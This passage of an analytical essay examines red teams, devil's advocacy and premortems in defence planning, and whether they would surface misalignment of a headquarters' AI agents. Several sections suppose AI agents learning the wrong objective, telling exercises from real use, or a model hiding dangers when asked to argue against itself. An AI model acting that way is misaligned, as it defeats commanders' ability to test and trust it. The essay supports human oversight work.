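The Red Cell wrote three-page memos. "The View from Usama's Cave" speculated about what Osama bin Laden was thinking, which made it a written form of adversary role-play. A Red Cell report of 13 March 2003 on exile for Saddam Hussein is numbered 107. If the cell numbered its reports from one, it was producing about six a month.

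SONAC sends the defence secretary a weekly report on matters he may not be hearing about from anyone else. According to Modern Civil Service, by November 2023 it had also run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, starting a year before Johnson's appointment. Such counts measure how busy a team is. Johnson gave some evidence of effect when he told the peers that SONAC had helped with a critical study of the British Army, and that the Army had accepted the findings and was working through an action plan. But he was describing his own office's success, and he gave no details that an outsider could check.

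Philip Mudd, a senior manager in the CIA's counterterrorism centre, did not object to what the Red Cell wrote, but he would always ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The officer whom Colby's staff interviewed in 1974 had asked nearly the same question.

### When planners agree and nothing happens

*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) is the fullest public account of a military red team facing this problem. Gerber served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. In 2013 the command's plans for Afghanistan and Syria depended on the assumptions that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from retaking the country after the NATO-led mission ended, and that Syria's civil war would soon bring down Bashar al-Assad. The red team argued that the Afghan forces might not be able to hold off the Taliban and that Assad might last longer than expected.

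The planners acknowledged both possibilities but struggled to put either into a formal plan. They had no clear process for developing a contingency plan unless someone ordered one. Adding a second scenario would have complicated an already complex job and brought them no credit. No rule required them to show decision-makers the alternatives.

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so events supported the red team on both points. This is slightly weaker evidence of the team's foresight than it seems, because a claim about what "might" happen is hard to get wrong, and the Afghan forces kept the Taliban out of Kabul for more than six years after the mission ended. Gerber also chose these examples knowing the outcomes, and she doesn't say how often the team raised doubts that proved unfounded. Still, if she remembers the planners' reaction correctly,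 a red team can persuade planners without changing their plan.

Suppose a red team today warned the same headquarters that its AI agents might learn to pursue the wrong objective. Even if the planners fully agreed, they would still give the commander a plan that depended on the agents, unless someone ordered them to work out how to move fuel and ammunition without those agents.

### Making planners answer

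Gerber takes her remedy from the intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for written analysis in US intelligence. The first version, issued in 2007, called for alternative analysis "where appropriate". The 2015 revision, as she describes it, requires analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside.

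For example, an analyst who expects a foreign government to survive the year might state that this depends on the army's loyalty. He would then describe how a coup could happen and say he thinks one is unlikely because the president has just replaced the generals. A reader who knows that the new generals are unhappy can see where the argument is weak. If the coup happens, a reviewer can find the mistake.

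In Gerber's version for war plans, the red team's findings would have to go to the commander, and the planners would have to record why they rejected any of them. A staff that relied on AI agents might write that it had set aside the possibility of misalignment because the agents had behaved well in every exercise. The commander could then ask whether the agents could tell they were in an exercise. Without the written reason, he might never learn that his staff's confidence came from exercises.

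The requirement would be fairly easy to evade, since a planner in a hurry can paste in the same sentence each time. Gerber herself quotes a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organisations often adopt red teaming "for optics". She offers no evidence that Directive 203 has made intelligence more accurate. An intelligence analyst can set out an alternative in a few paragraphs, but a planner who takes one seriously may need weeks of staff time and a reserve of trucks. The duty to explain is easy to meet, but it will not produce a second plan unless the commander funds one.

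She would also have planners audit their core assumptions at every review of a plan, and use forecasts to identify assumptions that need checking sooner. New planners might get a two-hour module on the subject. She would reserve permanent red teams for headquarters that plan continuously for large wars, such as Indo-Pacific Command, and suggests that Africa Command might manage with outside reviewers.

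Planners' first objection is that checking assumptions causes delay. Gerber replies that checking an assumption during planning takes far less time than discovering during an operation that it was false, which can mean months or years of costly adjustment. That is convincing if the assumption is false, but if it is true, the check has used time the staff may have needed, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. It is probably sensible to check only a few assumptions, chosen by a test such as Wilson's. Even that may be hard to get accepted in a department that treats moving too slowly as the greater danger in its AI strategy.

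Planners also fear that red teams will cause friction. Gerber answers that a red team supports the commander by testing the plan's logic before the plan is final, and that people who call this sabotage have misunderstood it. Yet she watched commanders and planners struggle with uncomfortable analysis even when they could see that it was valid. Zenko takes the worry more seriously. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, he said that staff officers sit beside the same people for 16 to 20 hours a day, and that dissent challenges the thinking of everyone around them. He concludes that we should assume they can't dissent, and that this is a reason to have a separate team.

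Zenko's point counts against part of Gerber's own programme, because she wants ordinary planners to do much of the challenging. A trained planner may spot a weak assumption and still say nothing, especially if a colonel in the same office wrote it. But a separate team has a drawback too. John Ridge, the British ministry's director of innovation, warned the peers that once an organisation has a unit with "challenge" in its title, people may think the problem is solved.

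Some officers say their wargames already do a red team's job. Gerber replies that wargames leave a plan's own assumptions untested. She accepts the complaint that red teams find problems and nothing changes, but attributes this to the system around them, so she wants to require a response to their findings.

### Which teams survived

The Army founded its red-team school in 2004, after planners had overestimated Iraq's security forces and missed the coming insurgency. Within a decade many combatant commands had adopted its methods. Joint doctrine began encouraging commanders to use red teams for independent review, but institutional support was already weakening. The school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, leaving the teaching scattered across service schools and online modules.

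Gerber writes that many commands kept red cells, which imitate the adversary, but dropped the standing red teams that examined their own side's reasoning. She blames a shortage of time and money, along with dislike of being challenged. She gives no figures and names no commands, so it is hard to say how complete the change was. A commander would have had understandable reasons for it, since a red cell that plays China helps the staff prepare for that adversary without criticizing their own work.

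In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would abolish SONAC. Pollard (2025), a junior minister, replied in *Ministry of Defence* that it had no plans to, and that about thirty staff would go on running red teams and wargames. The government did, however, change who was in charge. Malcolm Chalmers, formerly deputy director general of the defence think tank RUSI, became the defence secretary's strategic adviser and head of review and challenge in August 2025, according to RUSI's profile *Malcolm Chalmers*.

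Chalmers sets SONAC's tasks but does not manage its staff. In a separate answer, Pollard said that Chalmers was not a direct replacement for the director, though he would have many of the same responsibilities, and that a civil servant would run the office from day to day. Chalmers's duties also include challenging the Defence Board, the ministry's senior decision-making body, and he is supposed to reform how the department challenges policy and strategy.

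This arrangement may help the office, because its work now reaches the minister through Chalmers, a senior adviser who can argue for it in person. But Chalmers also advises the minister on strategy and works on the coherence of the department's strategy, so he may end up in charge of challenging ideas he helped to form.

Less is public about the office in 2026. In May Lester (2026), a retired air vice-marshal, wrote in *Give Process a Chance* that creating it was a useful attempt to bring stronger strategic thinking into the ministry, but could not by itself fix deeper weaknesses such as blurred authority. The next month John Healey, the defence secretary who had brought in Chalmers, resigned. Dan Jarvis succeeded him (Forces News, *Who is Dan Jarvis?*), becoming at least the fourth person to hold the job since SONAC's first director arrived. SONAC depends on the minister's attention, which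 its staff must win again after each change of minister.

### What they have said about AI

No CIA Red Cell paper on AI appears to be public. The Council on Foreign Relations lists two Red Cell memos as models for students, both from 2010. One is about keeping Western European support for the war in Afghanistan, and the other is about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The CIA has also released Red Cell papers on Saddam Hussein's possible exile, which it wrote in March 2003 and cleared for release in May 2018. With the same fifteen-year delay, a 2023 Red Cell memo on loss of control of AI would become public in about 2038.

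The cell may therefore have written such a memo already, but nobody outside government can credit it with raising the subject. Unclassified papers with "red cell" in their titles often come from think tanks that have borrowed the name. France's Red Team Défense has published some of its scenarios and employs science-fiction writers.

American military red teams seem to have left no public work on loss of control either. Gerber cites AI as a reason to bring the teams back. She warns that planning software can encode biases from its training data, obscure its reasoning and give confident answers based on unchecked assumptions. Her concern is that a tool will give bad advice. She does not raise misalignment or loss of control, though the assumption audit she proposes could cover both.

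For Britain, there is at least a transcript of an October 2022 session of the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. The committee questioned Johnson, Ridge and Nicholas Joad, the ministry's director of science and technology, about the future of the armed forces. When one peer asked Johnson to name three or four future threats, he chose nuclear weapons, anti-satellite and long-range precision weapons, and Russia.

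Joad called AI "quite a big threat". He meant that China had invested heavily in it, that a country without such a capability was probably "not in the game", and that China had a very different ethical framework. When Johnson raised AI himself, he described it as a field in which Britain and its allies were well ahead of China. The witnesses also discussed AI as something to invest in. They did not mention loss of control, and no peer asked about it.

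SONAC's best-known public appearance therefore fails at the first question of the four-question test. This is weaker evidence against the office than it may seem, because the peers were mostly interested in technology, procurement and the war in Ukraine, and ChatGPT was still five weeks from release. Johnson also declined to describe his most uncomfortable findings on the record and offered to send the committee details privately, so SONAC could have warned the minister about misaligned AI that same week without the peers hearing of it. However, he had an open invitation to name threats that others might overlook. Few defence officials were thinking about misaligned AI at the time, so a public warning would have been far more original then than in 2026.

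The ministry's later public statements do not suggest that anyone had changed its mind. In a written answer on frontier AI, reported by UK Defence Journal, Pollard spoke of both risks and opportunities, and the risk he stressed was that a few foreign jurisdictions dominate its development. This worry about dependence on other states may be sound, but it would be just as serious if every AI system did exactly what its developers wanted.

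Not all outside advice to the ministry has focused on loss of control either. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British defence and foreign ministries, argues that discussion often favours prominent issues such as AGI and autonomous weapons at the expense of others, and risks over opportunities. No public evidence connects the study with SONAC. A contrarian is also free to argue for worrying less about AGI, and among people already anxious about it, that would be more useful than arguing for more worry.

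In April 2026 CETaS, a British research centre on technology and security, urged the government to set up a standing, cross-disciplinary AI assessment function for national security, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026). The centre's researchers evidently thought existing bodies, including SONAC, were not enough. The proposed unit would monitor new approaches to building AI, but it would not necessarily question the ministry's own plans for using the technology.

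The American decision to keep the cells that play the enemy probably matters more for AI than anything in these documents. Those cells look for enemy action. It was the red teams' job to ask whether a headquarters' AI agents would obey their own commander, and many commands no longer have a red team.

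## Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A headquarters that has lost its red team can still tell one of its officers to argue against the plan, which takes little more than the officer's time. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since 1969 of devil's advocacy and the related method of dialectical inquiry. On the whole, an assigned advocate is better than no disagreement, but it is much less clear that the advocate can replace a colleague who really disagrees, especially on a subject the staff knows little about.

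### How an advocate builds a case

According to *Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary for analysts, the technique suits important questions with a strong consensus, or those on which a group has worked so long that its members no longer notice their assumptions. The advocate first writes down the favoured judgement, its key assumptions and the evidence for it. She picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, including any that nobody has stated, and checks the supporting information for gaps, doubtful sources and possible deception. Then she gathers evidence for a contrary view and makes the strongest case she can for it.

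The advocate's colleagues may end up more confident in their view, keep it but study the weak points, or revise it. Keeping it is a good result, since the consensus is often right. But the summary also lists a manager's wish to reaffirm the group's confidence in its judgement as a reason for using the technique. A manager who starts with that wish has more or less told the advocate what result to reach.

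Dialectical inquiry goes further than devil's advocacy because the challenger must also offer a rival plan. In 1981, the management scholar Richard Cosier called this the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suspected that groups could get the benefits without a rival plan. At the headquarters that relies on AI agents to route its supplies, a second group would write a supply plan that uses human dispatchers, and the staff would debate the two. This takes far more work, but it would have helped at Central Command, where planners accepted their red team's doubts and never wrote a second plan.

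### Advocates compared with groups that simply agree

In a much-cited laboratory study published in 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that worked on a business strategy problem by devil's advocacy, by dialectical inquiry or by discussion until they reached consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, the consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to go on working together, which has some value among officers who must work together for a year.

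In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) examined why dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy had outperformed consensus. Groups that used either conflict method produced better work than the average of their own members working alone. The consensus groups did not, so their discussions had added little to what a typical member already thought. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) tested fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning, and the conflict methods again outperformed consensus.

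The evidence is less clear on which of the two conflict methods is better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically pooled a disputed set of studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier reviewer of the same studies. Fjermestad found that experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies with practising managers favour dialectical inquiry. He suspects that leadership explains part of the gap, since real organisations have leaders and the experimental groups didn't. Managers who have written two plans may also be inclined to think the effort worthwhile.

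Later researchers cite Schwenk's second meta-analysis (1990) as evidence that artificial dissent improves group decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that finding but point out that the improvement may come from having a procedure to follow rather than from the disagreement itself. The cause need not concern a commander who only wants a better plan, but it matters a good deal if he is choosing between an appointed advocate and a real dissenter.

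### Advocates compared with people who mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, had doubted for years that a group could get the benefits of dissent from someone playing a part. She describes her first test of the idea in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer, so the researchers could script everything each participant read. The group had to agree on compensation for an injured person, in steps of $75,000 up to "over $525,000". Everyone began below $150,000.

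Some participants then read messages in which the whole group agreed with them. Others met a dissenter who wanted a high award. A third set met a dissenter who made the same arguments, but they knew the experimenter had asked this person to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the real dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the low award they had wanted from the start. This resembles the false confidence that the British defence ministry warns about.

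Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, later measured solutions rather than thoughts. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed from a script. The researchers compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. Even the advocate known to believe her argument had no such effect, although she differed from the real dissenter only in having been asked to argue it.

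Nemeth's explanation is that people respond to a devil's advocate as someone playing a role. She told an interviewer, Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that it isn't possible to argue with a person who is pretending. Since people can't change the advocate's mind, they don't try very hard, and they are at little risk of having to change their own.

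Suppose a colonel discovers that one of his captains privately distrusts the supply agents. Appointing her devil's advocate would protect her from colleagues who would resent the criticism, but if Nemeth is right, it would also give them a reason to stop taking her seriously. The colonel might do better to give her a place on the agenda to present her doubts as her own, provided he can protect her in some other way.

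The participants in these experiments read a stranger's lines on a screen and then wrote alone, unlike people in a staff meeting. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, at Göttingen, and his colleagues make this objection to the whole line of research, and they have studied groups whose members talk to each other.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers found out which option each person preferred, then formed some three-person groups whose members all agreed and others with a majority and a minority. Some of the groups used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, because people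 seem to look for contrary evidence when they have become less sure of themselves.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study why groups put more money into failing projects. Three-person groups, some whose members agreed and some whose members didn't, divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing course. This is the best evidence for using the two together. The advocate may have given the person in the minority an opening or stopped the majority from hurrying past the disagreement, but the experiment doesn't show which.

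The 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group has part of the information, and each part is misleading on its own, so the group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. Groups are bad at this. In the original experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate when everyone had all the information, but 18 per cent did when it was divided among the members. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but it didn't.

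Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested that idea again with 135 three-person groups, who chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. These groups did better still when one member already favoured the right candidate. It made no difference whether one person dissented or all three disagreed.

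The findings conflict less than they seem to, because most researchers who recommend devil's advocacy compared it with easy agreement, while most who criticise it compared it with a real dissenter. Nemeth's first experiment is an exception, because the advocate there seems to have hardened participants' opinions. An advocate is probably still worth having when everyone on a staff truly agrees, but if someone has unspoken doubts, finding that person is worth more.

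### From hiring decisions to forecasts about AI

None of these experimenters asked anyone to forecast the future of AI, and no public experiment on devil's advocacy seems to have involved such forecasts. A defence ministry could have run one without publishing it.

The hidden-profile results are the cleanest, but they may be the hardest to apply to forecasts about AI. The job candidates in such a task have a correct ranking, and someone in the group always holds each missing fact. Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI agents in 2032. More importantly, if nobody on the staff knows how a trained system can end up with the wrong objective, pooling what they know may not reveal it.

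Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, so her results don't depend on there being a right answer. But a group with more ideas isn't necessarily more accurate, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn against treating a livelier discussion as proof of a better decision. Greitemeyer and colleagues similarly question whether giving up on a losing course is always rational. A staff that drops its AI agents after one bad exercise may be cutting its losses or panicking, and it won't know which for some time.

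People's behaviour probably does carry over. Officers look for support for what they already believe, as managers do, and they can tell when a colleague is playing a part. Rank should make both problems worse.

### "The main danger is that a rival deploys first"

UFMCS illustrates devil's advocacy with the claim that the US government should not directly fund private schools. The advocate has to prove that it should, so she knows what she is arguing for. Suppose instead that a commander assigns an intelligence officer to argue against the common belief that the main danger of military AI is a rival deploying it first. That belief has at least two opposites, that the rival is less dangerous than people think and that something else is more dangerous.

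The belief rests on several key assumptions:

- The rival can field capable AI soon.
- Fielding it first would bring a lasting advantage.
- Whoever fields a system will control it.
- Moving faster makes one's own side safer.

The officer starts with the first, because she has studied the rival for ten years. She argues that its commanders don't trust software they haven't seen in combat, that its units rarely train with the systems they parade, and that subordinates who report failures lose their jobs. She concludes that her own side has more time than it thinks. The paper could be excellent and might well change the schedule, but its readers will still think of AI as something that states use against each other. It doesn't mention loss of control, so it fails the first question of the four-question test.

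The argument from misalignment, which starts with the third assumption, is that the main danger may be the headquarters' own agents, because they could pursue the wrong objective on the day they matter most. To make this case well, the officer would need to know how training can produce such a fault, as in CNAS's example of the agent and the coin, and why a clean test record doesn't rule it out. She would also need details about her own headquarters that no library has, such as which accounts the agents can use, who would notice if they went wrong, and whether anyone could still move fuel after switching them off.

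She may never get that far. The procedure tells her to pick the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, and for an expert on the rival, those are the assumptions about the rival. The plan doesn't mention the third assumption because the planners didn't realise they were making it. She also has little reason to keep looking, since she has already written a good challenge, as she was told to. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie argue in *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract published in Business Standard, that an assigned advocate gains little by pressing an unpopular argument and often lets the consensus win.

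In late 2026 she will at least have read about the summer's incidents, so she may add a paragraph warning that an AI system could escape control. At the meeting, a planner replies that the agents passed all their tests. She doesn't know what to ask next, and the discussion goes back to the rival.

A real dissenter, by contrast, might be an engineer on the same staff who ran those tests and doesn't trust the results. When the planner says the agents passed, she asks whether they could tell they were being tested. If he says operators can always switch them off, she asks who has tried it during a live exercise and what happened to the fuel convoys. Her colleagues can't assume she will drop the subject when the meeting ends, because she believes what she is arguing.

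The engineer has knowledge as well as conviction. Nemeth's experiments isolated the effect of conviction by giving the real dissenter and the devil's advocate the same scripted arguments. An officer assigned as devil's advocate in a headquarters has no script and must find the arguments herself. If she can't, the gap between her and a real dissenter will be wider than the one Nemeth measured.

Real dissenters have drawbacks too. The engineer could be wrong, and if she raises the same worry every week, people will stop listening. The finding that dissent helps even when every dissenter is wrong is somewhat reassuring, but the right answer was available to the group in that experiment.

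A commander with no such engineer can still do better than simply assigning a devil's advocate. Sunstein and Hastie suggest giving roles to experts who know different things, so he could borrow a machine-learning specialist and ask what worries her. He could also allow more time. Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, knowing that colleagues will question them about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a procedure can get to real dissent. An officer with several days might phone the people who administer the agents, which she would not do for a ten-minute debate.

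If a borrowed specialist brings up misalignment, the commander who invited her deserves much of the credit. No published paper seems to show an assigned devil's advocate on a defence staff raising misalignment without such help. Staffs have little reason to publish such papers, so some may exist that outsiders haven't seen.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A large language model can generate arguments for any side at any time, and it has no working relationship with a superior officer to protect. Researchers have begun adding models to group discussions, with mixed results.

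Alsobay and Rothschild (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, report an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event in a hidden-profile task. Some groups had no help, some got a single message urging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model increased the amount of information groups shared, mainly by drawing in the least engaged members, but it did not reliably make the groups' decisions more accurate.

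Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a larger effect the following year. They had 138 groups of three choose among candidates for a faculty job. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when people agreed too fast. It was not given the right answer. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) chose correctly. When the model wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) did, and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately.

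That is a big improvement, but it isn't clear how much came from the devil's advocate, because Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of message together. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they exchanged nearly 60 per cent more messages of agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people settle on an answer, which is nearly the opposite of what a red team is for. The researchers leave open whether such a facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

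Neither experiment involved rank. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did. The 96 participants were in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose instructions led them to prefer different options. The groups discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. In one version, a model posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send the model private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own so that nobody could tell their source.

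Juniors were more satisfied and found the atmosphere more relaxed when the model made its own counterarguments. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less alone in disagreeing, but another participant said they ignored the model more over time.

Lee and colleagues designed the private channel to protect juniors, but it made them feel worse. Their average rating for psychological safety, roughly how safe it felt to speak up, was 3.17 with the channel and 4.25 with no AI. The juniors watched the seniors dismiss their opinions because an AI had delivered them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In either version, the groups' final decisions mostly stayed as the seniors wanted.

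The Korean experiment had only 24 juniors, so its evidence is thin, but it fits what Nemeth found. In her work, a devil's advocate lost her effect when people knew that someone had assigned her the argument. In the Korean experiment, a real objection lost its force when it seemed to come from something with no opinion of its own. A captain who passes her doubts about the supply agents through a chatbot may be safer from the colonel but easier for him to ignore.

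None of these experiments shows whether a model shares its users' blind spots, because the participants chose from a short list of candidates, cities or contractors. On the future of AI, a model should have one clear advantage over the intelligence officer, because its training text very probably included misalignment research as well as defence journals. It could produce the second argument in seconds if asked.

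A model acting as devil's advocate may not raise misalignment unless someone asks about it. The models in these studies based their objections on the conversation so far, and if a staff has spent an hour on a rival's timetable, the natural counterargument is that the timetable is wrong. A ministry could easily test this by giving several models the same planning paper, asking each for the best case against it, and counting how often misalignment comes up unprompted. The result matters more for a model than for an officer, because if every headquarters uses the same model, they may all miss the same thing.

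Having an AI argue about the risks of AI is odder still. If the model playing devil's advocate also runs the supply agents, the staff is asking a possibly misaligned system to make the case against itself. A weak case might mean that the danger is small, or that the model is hiding it. Using another company's model would help, though models trained on similar text by similar methods may have similar faults. A strong case wouldn't show that a model is misaligned either, since the same model would argue the opposite on request. The staff shouldn't rely on the model's reassurances, but it can check individual arguments against test records and network permissions.

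It is probably best to keep the model out of the meeting. The officer assigned to attack the plan could use it beforehand to find arguments she doesn't know, check them with the engineers, and drop the ones they refute. If one of the rest convinces her, she can put it to the colonel as her own view.

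## Premortems on AI plans

In a premortem everyone attacks the plan, whereas a devil's advocate has to do it alone. Because the facilitator has already announced that the plan failed, nobody has to be the first to doubt it, and an officer can write down a worry about the supply agents without seeming disloyal. It is less certain that any officer will think of that worry. That depends a good deal on how the facilitator words the announcement and who is in the room.

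### How to run one

In a premortem, a leader briefs the team on a plan and tells them to imagine that it has failed. Each member silently writes down reasons for the failure, and the group then shares them in turn. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, asks people especially to include reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention. The project manager reads out the first reason, and after the session reviews the whole list for ways to strengthen the plan.

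Klein showed a class in 2022 why the writing comes first. McDermott (2023), who works at the American research organisation MITRE, was in the audience. Klein gave people time to read the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. He then asked who had silently questioned it, and hands went up, including McDermott's. She had noticed the odd order of events but assumed that Klein had a reason for it, as a captain may well assume about a colonel.

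Writing alone also keeps people from copying each other. In ordinary brainstorming, the loudest people dominate and the rest follow them or go off on a tangent, according to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy sites. At the Savannah River nuclear site, facilitators allow no talking for up to 20 minutes and move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. They then ask each person for one reason at a time, so that the first speaker can't list everyone else's reasons before they get a turn.

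In one of Klein's own cases, a team was preparing advanced algorithms for military air-campaign planners. A man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait for hours. The developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team adopted it.

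McDermott recommends a version that takes less than half an hour. The facilitator pretends to have a crystal ball that shows the failure but not the reasons for it. People get two minutes to write down reasons, and answers as vague as "budget" don't count. At the end, they get two more minutes to write what they personally could do to prevent the failure. This would suit a busy headquarters, but in two minutes people will mostly write what is already on their minds. An officer trying to work out how an agent could have learned the wrong objective would probably need the full 20 minutes.

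### What the experiments measured

Klein's article popularised a figure that he got slightly wrong. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that people who imagined an outcome as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it, but that the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. EFCOG and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) both repeat versions of the mistake.

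Later researchers have measured people's confidence in a plan, the reasons they give for its failure and, in a few cases, how well they then perform. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another.

The best-established effect of premortems is on confidence in a plan. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) tested the technique with 178 students, who judged a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or served as a control group. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the students were right to lose confidence or to regain it.

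In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to judge a university's plan for handling a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a follow-up with 43 students, they found no difference between premortems done alone and in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

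The evidence on reasons is thinner but more interesting for defence. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes two experiments. In the first, 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for signs of fraud, and those who used a premortem found more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. The second, by Dan Gallop and colleagues, involved 101 experienced project professionals from government and the defence industry. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a real project that had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior faculty then scored the teams' answers without knowing which method each team had used.

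The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding risks that the real project had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem can reveal dangers that planners have overlooked. But the participants were engineers and programme managers looking for faults in an engineering project. A headquarters staff knows much less about how a trained AI system goes wrong than these participants knew about engineering projects.

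EFCOG has the largest record of real use, with 39 premortems at Savannah River that took an average of three hours and produced 1,232 risks, or about 32 each. On the projects that went on to a full risk register, 74 per cent of the 425 registered risks came from the premortem. The premortem came first, though, so it could pick up the obvious risks before any other review did. The rest came from later reviews in which teams went through the project activity by activity, often using lists of topics as prompts. EFCOG didn't count how many failures the premortems prevented.

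The most relevant test of actual performance involved 52 US Army cadets. Veinott's research group at Michigan Technological University had them work in teams through six timed field exercises. The teams used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach and took no longer. *Premortem light*, which appears to describe the same trials, reports that the plans were also better. However, field exercises give quick and obvious feedback, whereas a commander might not learn for years whether a premortem had improved a plan for AI agents.

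A much larger set of studies is less encouraging. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) tested 2,345 people online, most of them in three preregistered studies about basketball predictions, fantasy football and health goals, and the rest in an anagram pilot. Depending on the study, they compared the premortem with imagining success, imagining an outcome that could be good or bad, or doing nothing. The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

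For a military staff, the obvious cause of failure outside its control is the enemy. A planner explaining why her plan failed will find it more comfortable to write that the rival jammed the network than that she approved AI agents she didn't understand. If the finding by Gandhi and colleagues carries over to officers, a premortem could push a staff towards the state-rivalry framing even though nobody has mentioned a rival.

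But the participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, and a team may be less prone to this bias. The intelligence officer can name the logistics officer's mistake without embarrassment because it is outside her control. The bias is more likely to persist where the whole headquarters shares the blame, as it would for the decision to trust the agents.

### Three ways to announce the failure

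Suppose a corps headquarters plans to use AI agents over the next year to merge intelligence reports, route supplies and rank courses of action for the commander, with a few officers approving what the agents produce. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the familiar argument that staffs should be smaller and built around AI because the current system is too slow for a war with an adversary such as China.

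In a premortem on an AI plan, the facilitator asks participants to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed, then to write down why. Most will probably write about people and institutions. For example, officers didn't trust the agents and kept doing the work by hand, or the headquarters bought the software without changing how it plans. An article on military planning in War on the Rocks attributes failed AI projects mainly to institutions that don't adapt, and says the problem is rarely technical. Someone who has followed the experiments at the US Army War College might write that language models weren't suited to high-level planning, a possibility that an article in Military Strategy Magazine raises.

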